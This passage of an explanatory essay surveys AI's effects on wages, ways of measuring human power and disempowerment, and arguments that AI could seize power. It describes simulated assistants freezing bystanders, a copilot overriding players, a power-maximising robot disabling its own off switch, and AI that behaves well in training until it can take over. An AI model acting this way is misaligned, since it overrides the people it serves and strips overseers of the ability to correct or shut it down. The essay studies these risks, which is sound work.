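| Automates tasks | A robot that installs cables | Falls | Falls |
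| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Rises | Rises |
| Lets less expert workers do expert tasks | A finger sensor that replaces a laboratory blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |

Workers who gain from one machine can lose from the next. When British inventors mechanised spinning, cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers. Factories later mechanised weaving, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century. British wages eventually recovered as railways, new industries and offices created work that required new skills. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers were in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

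New tasks do not always help the people whose work disappears. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work in America was in factories and offices, where automation was also displacing people. After 1980, new work was mostly in professional, technical and managerial jobs, many of which required far more education. Workers' share of American manufacturing income fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

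Brynjolfsson (2022) calls one danger of building AI that imitates people the "Turing Trap". As machines become better substitutes for workers, he argues, workers lose bargaining power and depend more on whoever controls the technology. If AI instead extends what people can do, they keep the power to demand a share of what it produces. He thinks this kind of AI would also create far more value by making new products and abilities possible, but that technologists, executives and policymakers currently have too much incentive to automate.

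In his argument, economic complementarity does more than raise pay, because it also lets people refuse to cooperate. If the AI in the case of the owners still needed engineers or nurses, for example, those workers could demand something in return. But Brynjolfsson assumes that society can keep choosing AI that needs people. That choice becomes more expensive if a machine can do the whole job better and more cheaply.

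### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what would happen to wages if machines could do all economically valuable work, an ability he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). His model assumes that the computing needed for any given task eventually becomes finite, even if it remains large, and that the total supply of computing grows without limit. "Computing" here includes the energy and machinery for physical work.

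He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. An economy cannot keep growing unless it does more bottleneck work or the value of that work rises without limit. He suggests this may include producing energy and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests it might include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

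Machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people might still do some of it alongside them. If people alone did one kind, their limited hours would hold back everything else as computing grew, so it would be worthwhile to assign computing to that work too. Some supplementary work might remain entirely human because using computing for it would not be worth the cost.

The relationship between people and computing then changes. Before AGI, more computing can make an hour of human work more valuable, because production needs both. After AGI, people and computing can do the same essential work, so their contributions simply add up. In the simplest version of the model, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

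output = A × (Q + H).

Q is the amount of computing, H is the amount of computing that could replace all human work, and A is the output from one more unit of computing. Another data centre increases Q, and therefore output, but does not raise the value of a person's hour. Computing therefore no longer complements human work in this economy, even though people still work.

Suppose computing can do an hour of bookkeeping for $2. An employer then has no reason to pay a bookkeeper more than $2 an hour for the same work. If bookkeepers charged less, employers would hire them and use the computing elsewhere, and competition for bookkeepers would push their pay back up to $2. If an hour of roof repair cost $30 to do with computing, a bookkeeper who could also repair roofs would earn more by changing jobs. In Restrepo's model, people move to whichever task they can do that would take the most computing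 to replace, and the cost of that computing determines what they earn.

This limit also applies to work that remains entirely human. If guides could charge more for a tour than it would cost to replace them with computing, someone would automate the tours. In the model, the tours stay human only because there are enough guides to keep their pay below that cost.

The $2 wage applies to one occupation, and Restrepo does not predict that everyone would become poor. He argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, so competitive employers would have to pay them at least what they could earn there. This assumes that people and computing are the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone also need land, they have to compete for it with the AGI economy. Restrepo replies that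 wages and income from land would still rise in total, but people who own no land could still be worse off.

Even if wages rise, their share of a growing economy shrinks toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. At the upper figure for the brain, ten billion people would supply about one part in 10²⁶ of the total. He puts present computing capacity at 10²¹ calculations a second, which is equivalent to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, although software might need far fewer calculations than a brain to do the same job.

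The path to this outcome could be smooth or abrupt. If computing is scarce, firms automate one task at a time and workers gradually move to others. If computing is plentiful and automation is limited by know-how, each breakthrough can eliminate a kind of work at once. Workers whose skills are automated last may earn very high wages for a time, then see them drop suddenly.

### Arguments for lasting human work

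The principle of comparative advantage suggests that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires him, because typing would take time away from her legal work. AI would likewise have better uses for its time than some of the work people can do. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* as a reason trade with people might continue.

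Restrepo accepts part of this argument, which is why wages in his model stay above zero. But the lawyer cannot add hours to her day, whereas an AI economy can add computing until it does both kinds of work. People can still trade with it, but the cost of computing sets the terms. Comparative advantage therefore means that people will still have something to do, but it might not pay enough to live on.

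Others expect human bottlenecks to keep wages high. If AI does nine of the ten steps in developing a drug, the people who do the tenth become more valuable as the other nine speed up. Restrepo agrees that this can happen for a time, but in his model the wage premium ends when AI can do the tenth step. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about his first premise, that machines will eventually be able to do every task at a finite cost. If even one essential task stays out of reach, people who can do it could remain very well paid.

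Demand for human company challenges that premise more directly. Restrepo argues that enough computing could make up for the missing "human touch". He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, is always available and never gets tired, and he asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. Many patients who mainly want to feel better probably would not, but a patient who wants another person to understand her wants something that no amount of computing provides. If spending on human company kept pace with incomes, wages for that work could grow with the economy, contrary to his model.

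It is uncertain how many people could live on such work. In the world of the owners, most of the spending would come from a few very rich customers. A musician who plays at their parties might earn a good living, but only as long as they still preferred human musicians.

### Present evidence and proposals for pro-worker AI

The available examples suggest that AI can both replace workers and create new work. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the number of professional translators in the United States has declined modestly as translation software has improved. Data science barely existed as a named occupation before 2008 and employed 246,000 Americans in 2024, although it grew out of the spread of digital data in general. Neither example measures AI's overall effect on jobs. Productivity studies do not show it either, because a company whose support staff become 30% more productive might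 serve more customers or employ fewer people.

In a 2024 survey, 52% of American workers were worried about AI's effect on their jobs. Among those who used AI at work, 42% expected it to reduce their future opportunities, compared with 30% of those who did not. These fears may turn out to be wrong.

Ride-hailing apps are an older example of employment and pay moving in opposite directions. They made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets unnecessary. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60%, which on its own would make the technology look good for drivers, but their average earnings fell relative to other workers'.

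Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want more "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that makes human expertise more valuable. One of their examples is a Schneider Electric tool that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faults. It reportedly halved the time needed to write maintenance reports, but there are no data on its effect on wages. Another is a feature in a Chinese food-delivery app that converts speech to text and back, so that couriers with impaired hearing can talk to customers. These couriers had received lower customer ratings than others, and the feature closed the gap.

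The three economists argue that companies may not adopt such tools without encouragement, even if the tools are useful, because employers can profit from making workers easier to replace. When skilled workers earn more than they could elsewhere, automating their jobs shifts money to shareholders, so a company may automate them even if total productivity falls. The economists also blame the AI industry's pursuit of machines that exceed all human abilities.

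Their nine proposals include supporting pro-worker AI in health care and education, removing a bias in how the tax code treats investment, giving workers more influence over technology, and protecting workers' expertise from being copied without compensation. They also favour looser licensing rules and more AI expertise in government.

The case for pro-worker AI depends on current systems being unreliable. The economists argue that an automated system has to work almost perfectly, while an adviser can be useful despite its mistakes, as a stethoscope helps a doctor without replacing her. But the user has to notice the mistakes, and participants in the study by Shi and colleagues became worse at noticing them when the AI helped. The case also weakens as AI becomes more reliable. The economists doubt that AGI is close, but if they are wrong, the new tasks their policies create might also be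 automated, though the policies could still give people time to adjust.

### Is complementarity necessary or sufficient?

Workers can do valuable work for an employer without having any control over it. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that helps cleaners with disabilities plan and check their work, with Flex, the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology, but the assistant is meant to increase the cleaners' autonomy, while Flex appears to be designed for central control. Similarly, an AI steward that people couldn't remove could pay human nurses generously because patients recover better with them, and the nurses would still be unable to dismiss it. Complementarity is therefore not enough for augmentation, which also requires that people keep a say.

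Complementarity is not strictly necessary either. Even if the removable steward did every part of its job better than any official, so that adding people would only make the service worse, voters could still dismiss it. They would need people able to take over, but those people's work would not have to be worth its cost in the market. A state could pay officials to keep practising how to run pensions and hospitals, much as it pays reserve soldiers who may never fight.

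Without complementarity, though, people need another source of power. Workers whom an economy needs can bargain by withholding their labour, even if the law gives them few rights. When nobody needs their labour, they depend much more on votes, courts and property. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from computing either through a universal income or by treating computing as a public resource and distributing the returns. If the owners in the fourth case paid a universal income voluntarily, everyone else would be as dependent on them as before. A public share in the computing would give people a claim of their own, provided a court could make the owners honour it.

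## Power and disempowerment: how they are defined and measured

Votes, courts and property would give people different kinds of power in an economy that no longer needed their work. Property lets a person do more with her own life, while a vote gives her a small say in what a government does. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) separates several kinds of power to examine whether AI could gain power without people losing any.

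### Power to do things and power over people

Power to do things is the capacity to act in a broad range of ways. Money and technologies with many uses give people this kind of power. Bales concentrates on the part that people need to build a good life, such as the ability to get food and shelter and to form friendships. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do.

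Power over a person does not always disempower her. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays in which position, but the players have agreed to this, and he uses his power to improve their skills and careers. Bales therefore counts power over people as disempowering them only if it is illegitimate, and he mostly leaves open what makes power legitimate. On one view he discusses, power over a person is legitimate if it benefits her. On a stricter view, whoever holds the power must also be using it in order to benefit her. An AI that hired people at good wages purely to advance its own goals would meet only the first standard.

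He then distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power. Domination, as he uses the word, means being under someone's illegitimate power. He accepts that such power can exist without being used, but concentrates on cases where it is used. Incapacitation means losing the capacity to build a good life. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Applied to the four cases, these notions give different answers:

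| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | No | No | No |
| The removable steward | No, if the voters' control makes its power legitimate | No | No |
| The irremovable steward | Depends on whether good government is enough to make its power legitimate | No | Yes, as far as it decides where society is heading |
| The owners | Probably, by the owners rather than the AI | Not while the payments continue | Not of humanity, because the owners are human |

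Residents under the irremovable steward can still build good lives, so someone who looked only for incapacitation would find nothing wrong there.

### Whether AI's gain has to be people's loss

If one party has illegitimate power over another, the second is disempowered by definition. But a party can gain the power to do things without disempowering others. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential, and her patients gain power too, because healthy people can do more than sick ones.

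The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money, computing and other resources help with almost any goal. This claim is about power to do things. Bales points out that anyone who concludes directly from it that people will lose power has switched from one meaning of "power" to the other.

He thinks two better arguments remain. AI might seek power over people as a means to its goals, whether to use their labour or to prevent them from shutting it down or building a rival. It might also take resources that people need, or change the world in ways that leave them in a worse position, without trying to control anyone. For example, a farmer who loses her water supply to a data centre has lost power even though nobody has given her an order.

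The argument from control holds only if AI's abilities fall within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where the AI is strong enough to control people but not so strong that their labour is useless to it and their resistance harmless. In Restrepo's model, for example, people eventually contribute almost nothing to total output, so an AI would have little reason to control them for their work. It could still have reason to take their resources, whether or not they were useful or dangerous.

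An AI also has reason to take control by force only if force works better than trade. War harms even the winner, so countries often buy from each other what they might have seized. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation from them and from the AI systems they still controlled, and people might ally with one of its rivals.

How much people would lose depends largely on the scope and duration of the AI's goals. A system that only has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute would gain nothing from controlling civilisation. But if its goal were to make as much money as possible, with no end date, it could use nearly everything, including what people need to live.

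Bales ends with ten claims that bear on whether people would be radically disempowered. Four concern goals:

1. Some AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Some of those goals will extend over long periods and large scales.
3. People will lack the control over these goals needed to make them compatible with human flourishing.
4. The goals will give the systems a reason to seek power.

Another three concern the means of getting power:

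5. Some of these systems will be far more capable than people at relevant tasks.
6. They will outnumber people.
7. People will voluntarily hand them a great deal of power.

The last three concern the circumstances:

8. The Goldilocks zone exists.
9. Force will work better than peaceful cooperation.
10. AI will gain power in situations where its gain is someone else's loss.

Disempowerment could occur even if some of these claims were false, and it would not be certain if all were true. Bales considers the existing arguments for them speculative and the question unsettled. He was writing in April 2024, and the growth in AI time horizons that METR has measured supports the claim about capability. That growth is little evidence about AI's goals, and no evidence about whether an AI would do better by using force than by trading.

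### Absolute and relative power

Absolute power is how much a person or group can achieve, and relative power is how that compares with what others can achieve. Bales imagines a future in which people keep their absolute power but lose most of their relative power. They keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People can do at least as much as they can today, but they have no say in nearly everything that happens.

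Bales classes this as disenfranchisement, though he accepts that some would not call it disempowerment at all. He finds it hard to separate the choice of word from whether such a future would be bad, which depends partly on what the AI systems did with the galaxy.

Relative power matters most where interests conflict. If a bidder's savings double while her rival's grow a thousandfold, she can afford more than before, but her rival can still outbid her for a house. People on Earth would be in a similar position if AI systems ever competed with them for the planet. Bales suggests that the systems might leave it alone because they cared a little about people, or because people had weapons destructive enough to deter them. Deterrence depends on people's absolute power to do serious damage, which could protect them even if they were far weaker than the AI systems overall.

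When AI serves only some people, everyone else's relative power can also fall. People who don't own the AI might be able to travel, study and buy far more than their grandparents could, but they would have almost nothing to bargain with if they disagreed with the owners about how to use a river or a city.

### One person's power and humanity's

Under Bales's definition, humanity still has influence if civilisation follows the whims of a single human dictator, so the owners do not disenfranchise humanity. The definition suits his question of whether AI would take power from human beings, but a society could satisfy it while nearly everyone in that society had lost all influence.

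The reverse problem arises with the removable steward. One vote among millions almost never changes a result, so a single voter has hardly more power over her steward than a resident has over the irremovable one. The difference is that voters together can remove their steward, and adding up each person's individual power would largely miss this.

### A scale of human agency and a test for permanence

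Sienicki and Sienicki measure the influence of people as a whole. They rate effective human agency at a given time from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective influence). For a high value, people need the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. They do not need to supervise every action of an AI or understand every part of their infrastructure.

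The scale gives only a direction. It has no units and no threshold below which people count as disempowered, so a value of 0.6 means nothing until someone specifies how to assess it. Sienicki and Sienicki name two things an assessor would have to settle: how influence is distributed and which decisions people can still contest. In the world of the owners, an assessor could defend a value near 1 because humans make all the decisions, or near 0 because almost everyone is excluded from making them. If citizens controlled their schools and hospitals but had no say over an AI that commands the army, the value would depend on how much weight the assessor gave to each.

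Under their test, disempowerment is permanent if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Suppose two countries both score 0.1 today. In the first, an AI took over during an emergency, but an election is due next year and trained officials are ready to return. In the second, the constitution forbids any change and the last trained officials died long ago. Only the second country might meet the test.

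A second quantity describes people's prospects rather than their present state. It is the probability that they will keep or regain meaningful agency if a specified hazardous process occurs. If that probability is 0.3, the chance of permanent loss is 0.7, which is a high risk but does not show that the loss has already happened.

The second part of the test is hard to apply. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a collapsed civilisation's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will, and the same is true of lost influence. An assessor would need evidence of what keeps blocking recovery, such as an AI that defeats every attempt. By the time the evidence was conclusive, it would be too late to act, so the test is more useful for describing what to avoid than for deciding when to intervene.

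### Measuring a person's options in bits

Researchers who study artificial agents use a more exact but narrower measure. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a single quantity behind things as different as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and the money in a bank account, all of which give their holder more options. They measured how much difference an agent's actions can make to what it later perceives, rather than how many actions it can take, because several actions can have the same result.

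The measure uses mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another on average, in bits. If a lamp always follows its switch, seeing the lamp reveals which of two positions someone chose, which is up to one bit. If the lamp flickers at random, seeing it reveals nothing. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce between the actions, A, and the later state, S:

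empowerment = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S | A)].

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. If every sequence of actions has exactly one result, H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, so empowerment in this case is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) sets out. With base-2 logarithms, each extra bit of empowerment means twice as many reachable states.

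A woman who cannot drive, for example, can take a bus to any of seven towns for the day or stay at home, which gives her eight outcomes, or 3 bits. If the bus company cuts all but one route, she has two outcomes, or 1 bit. An AI assistant then offers to drive her to any of fifteen towns.

| Situation | Reachable outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Buses to seven towns | 8 | log₂ 8 = 3 bits |
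| A bus to one town | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| The assistant drives her to any of fifteen towns | 16 | log₂ 16 = 4 bits |
| The same, but the assistant could refuse any trip and never does | 16 | log₂ 16 = 4 bits |

The last two rows have the same score because the calculation uses what the assistant actually does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes this explicit by averaging over the assistant's possible actions, weighting each by how likely the assistant is to take it. A refusal that never happens has a weight of zero. The score would fall if the assistant started refusing trips, but the ability to refuse does not change it. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a steward that governs well but cannot be removed from a removable one that provides the same choices.

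A stricter measure could count only the outcomes the woman can reach whatever the assistant does. If all seven bus routes were running and the assistant could not stop them, she would have 3 bits. If the assistant could stop the buses, only staying at home would be guaranteed, which is one outcome and 0 bits.

### What the bit count leaves out

Klyubin and colleagues deliberately defined empowerment by what the agent perceives. In their example, a person can make a neuron in her brain fire, and a neurosurgeon could see that she controls it. If the person herself never perceives any effect, this control adds nothing to her empowerment. By this definition, an interactive version of Nozick's experience machine could give its user enormous empowerment, since everything she perceived would respond to her choices. Later work often uses states of the world instead, so an agent's choices count only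 if they change something real.

Empowerment can also count options that are worthless to the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an AI that maximises a person's empowerment may give her wide influence over things irrelevant to all her goals rather than let her achieve every one of them. For example, a choice among 1,024 wallpaper patterns counts as 10 bits of empowerment, while a choice among 16 destinations counts as only 4.

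An outcome can carry full information about a person's goal without achieving it. Suppose a lift has eight buttons, each wired to a different wrong floor. Anyone who knows the wiring can tell which floor she wanted from where she gets out, so the result carries a full 3 bits about her goal, even though she never reaches it. In simulations of simple random environments, empowerment, information about goals and success in reaching them were correlated, but they ranked the same situation best only about half the time.

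A measure based on success avoids the problem of the lift. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, list the goals a person might have and estimate, for each, the probability p that she would reach it if she tried. In the version they favour, her power is

power = log₂ (sum of p² over all the goals).

Someone who can choose among eight certain outcomes again has 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, is worth 0 bits. Each of the four results can be reached with a probability of one half, so the squares sum to 4 × ¼ = 1, and the base-2 logarithm of 1 is 0.

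The measure also allows for human error. A person facing thousands of options may choose badly, so adding more can reduce her power. However, somebody has to draw up the list of goals, and if "dismiss the steward" is not on it, the two stewards may again get the same score. Even if it is, a single voter has almost no chance of bringing about a dismissal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) mentions the alternative of measuring a group's power by the goals its members could reach together. That would count the voters' ability to dismiss their steward as power.

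### Training AI to help one person

Researchers have also used such measures as a goal for AI, because an assistant can give a person more options without knowing what she wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) believed they were the first to use the idea successfully with human users, in *AvE*.

The first experiment placed a simulated person in the middle of a grid, shut in by four blocks that only the assistant could move. An assistant that maximised her empowerment got her to her goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. Another assistant tried to guess her goal. When it had to choose between two candidates, one of them correct, it also succeeded every time, in an average of 2.6 steps. When any square might be the goal, it failed half the time, because it sometimes put a block on her goal. Increasing a person's options is therefore a slower way to help, but a safer one when her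 goal is uncertain.

Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. The researchers compared an ordinary copilot with one that also earned a reward for keeping the craft easy to control. Exact empowerment would have taken too long to calculate, so they used a rough substitute, the spread of the craft's final positions in ten random simulated flights. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the other.

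Players also rated their control over the craft higher with the second copilot, at 4.7 out of 7 rather than 3.6, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they asked. The study is so far better evidence that the copilot improved players' landings than that it gave them more control. When the researchers gave the substitute for empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing.

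*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The method uses the model's uncertainty to find the important decisions in a program, and the assistant helps the programmer reach those points.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 400 randomly generated layouts of a small grid. Each contained a user, an assistant and a bystander whom the assistant was not instructed to help. The researchers trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer her goal and help her reach it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her actions had less influence on what happened next than with an assistant that acted at random.

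| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered, assistant maximises user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the square the bystander wanted and then stood on that square for the rest of the run. The 96% figure comes from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant that maximised empowerment already assumed she would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

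These percentages include any loss of influence, however small. Because the trained assistant is compared with a random one, failing to help can also count as disempowerment. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the trained assistant left her there, whereas a random one might have freed her by accident. All the people were simulated and did not adapt to what the assistant did.

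One remedy is to train the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a busy street or office.

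A simple sum also lets a large gain for one person outweigh another person's loss of everything. Heitzig and Potham avoid part of this problem by giving each person a penalty of 1/2^power and having the AI keep the total low. Two people with 1 bit of power each have penalties of ½, for a total of 1. If the AI takes away one person's last choice, her penalty rises to 1, and the total is above 1 however much power the other person gains.

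This protection fails once a second person gains. Three people with 1 bit each have a total penalty of 1.5. If one of them drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3, the total falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. Raising one of the formula's settings, which is 1 in the basic version, strengthens the protection. Under the rule that Heitzig and Potham derive, the setting would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last choice between two options against any gains to eight billion others who also start with 1 bit each.

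Heitzig and Potham's first paper reports only one experiment with this approach, involving one simulated person. A locked door separated her from her goal, and the robot did not know her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of her way. With only one person, the experiment could not test how the formula divides power among people.

Heitzig and Potham also worked out how a robot that maximises human power would treat its own off switches. If it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually keep the pause button working and disable the destroy button, because people would lose power if they lost its help for good. It would leave the destroy button working only if it thought people were very unlikely to press it. If it considered its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button as well. An AI trained to maximise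 human power could therefore become a steward that people cannot remove. To make people less dependent on the AI, Heitzig and Potham suggest having it plan as though there were a small chance that it would start acting at random, or even reducing people's power.

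## The argument that AI systems would seize power

According to Heitzig and Potham, an AI trained to increase people's power might disable its own off switch for their benefit. Most writers who fear a takeover, in which AI systems seize power against the will of the people who held it, worry instead that companies will build capable AI that pursues some goals its makers did not intend. Since power helps with most goals, such an AI would have a reason to gain it, and one of its attempts might succeed in a way that people could not reverse.

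An AI would not have to be conscious or hate anyone to seize power. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who gets in its way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. So is a person who tries to switch it off, because the ball is less likely to reach the top if the AI stops running. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this reasoning only conditionally. They argue that extra resources or continued operation would help a system only under some objectives and constraints, so a capable AI need not seek power.

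### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The claims concern AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands the world well enough to see what it would gain from power over people.

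| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that would seek power in unintended ways is much easier to build than AI that would not, and still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed AI seeks power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
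| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate claims. The first two claims now look much stronger than in 2021, since companies compete to sell agents that plan and act. Treating both as certain and keeping his other four figures gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%.

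Carlsmith's estimate covers only AI that takes power against its makers' intentions. It leaves out futures in which AI gives power to the wrong people, including the world of the owners.

Critics also question his last premise, arguing that any sufficiently intelligent AI might come to see what is right and use its power well. Carlsmith doubts this. He argues that if engineers built an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would not lead it to discover that it ought to win. He objects to AI forcing people to share power with it before they understand the choice, though he allows that sharing power may turn out to be right and doesn't think that people have a deep right to power over AI.

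### What multiplying the premises can hide

Carlsmith's fifth figure, 40%, is meant to apply to a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Companies in that world failed to prevent the damage, even though they had reasons to and probably had warnings. Such a world is hard to keep in mind while estimating, and a reader who pictures today's world instead will probably choose too low a number. If the right figure were 80%, the overall probability would double.

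The estimate also depends on the number of premises. People seldom give a claim more than about 90%, so almost any argument looks unlikely once someone has divided it into enough steps. Six claims at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%. Carlsmith tested this by restating his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This was a weak test, because he was already used to his earlier answer. Using fewer premises can also mislead, because people can overlook that a single broad claim requires several things to go wrong.

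The product is also a lower bound, since a takeover could happen even if one of the premises were false. Someone might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying one set of factors for every kind of AI catastrophe, because this obscures how differently each kind would happen.

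### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and president of MIRI, consider an AI takeover close to certain. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). MIRI's research leaders put the probability of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively. Multiplying the probabilities of six claims gives 90% only if those probabilities average about 98%.

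Carlsmith's argument depends on every step holding, whereas MIRI thinks that many different routes lead to the same outcome, because most goals that an AI might end up with are incompatible with human life. MIRI's essay compares these possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. The two therefore disagree partly about what happens by default if nobody manages to choose the AI's goals.

MIRI expects AI systems to have the wrong goals because engineers do not write those goals. They train a network until it behaves well, and training may instil a goal that only coincided with good behaviour at the time. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food when it was a reliable sign of nutrition, and people later invented junk food, which satisfies the taste without providing the nutrition. MIRI expects the same kind of divergence in AI, but with no chance to learn from it, since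 the first superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide.

Critics of the book mostly argue that its premises are not well supported. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that it does not fully explain some of them, and Kraus (2025) states his objection in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) expected the book, given its title, to be full of evidence, but found the evidence lacking. They have a stake in the debate, since they report that their critics say their work will destroy the world, but their complaint is fair to the extent that the book relies on analogies such as evolution.

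A year after the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed what had happened since. It points to agents that automate hours of programming and to an Anthropic model with the hacking ability of a nation state. It also points to AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, a kind of evidence the book did not have.

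Other researchers now give figures between Carlsmith's and MIRI's. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, puts the chance that misaligned AI stops people "going about life normally" within a year at perhaps 20%. Shlegeris's figure, unlike Hubinger's, includes wars and other harms from which humanity could recover.

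### How far an AI's goals would reach

An AI could be good at long tasks without having any goal beyond them. Carlsmith gives some weight to the possibility that companies will not need strategic agents. A firm could automate its chief executive's planning with separate systems, one to propose plans, another to predict earnings, and a third to predict whether a panel of people would judge each plan legal and ethical. None of these systems would have the goal of making the company rich. He also warns that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a machine needs for a task.

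However, his example also counts against his argument, because the separate systems together plan for the company's earnings. The combination is therefore a strategic agent even if no part of it is. People could check its work at each step, but this would slow it down, and a competitor might leave people out.

MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because the world keeps disrupting plans and only a persistent system will finish. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that finds a new line whenever its opponent blocks the old one. But Stockfish also supports the opposing view, because it persists within a game and does nothing to ensure that it gets to play another. Longer time horizons on software tasks likewise show only that AI has become more persistent within a task.

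Companies may supply longer-lasting goals themselves, for example by employing an AI to increase their market share over ten years.

### Whether training would produce cooperative AI

Carlsmith gives a 60% probability that his third premise is false. He argues that an AI only has to be safe in the situations it will actually meet, and its owners can control some of those. Rewarding an AI for good behaviour and strongly penalising visible attempts to gain power might remove much of the danger. Companies also face lawsuits, regulation and angry customers if they deploy an AI they do not trust.

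MIRI replies that an AI's behaviour in training is poor evidence of how it would behave once it could take over. It argues that giving someone power in a board game, while she knows you are watching, would not show whether she would abuse real power. It adds that even people of modest intelligence can behave well until they get a chance to take over, so a superintelligence certainly could.

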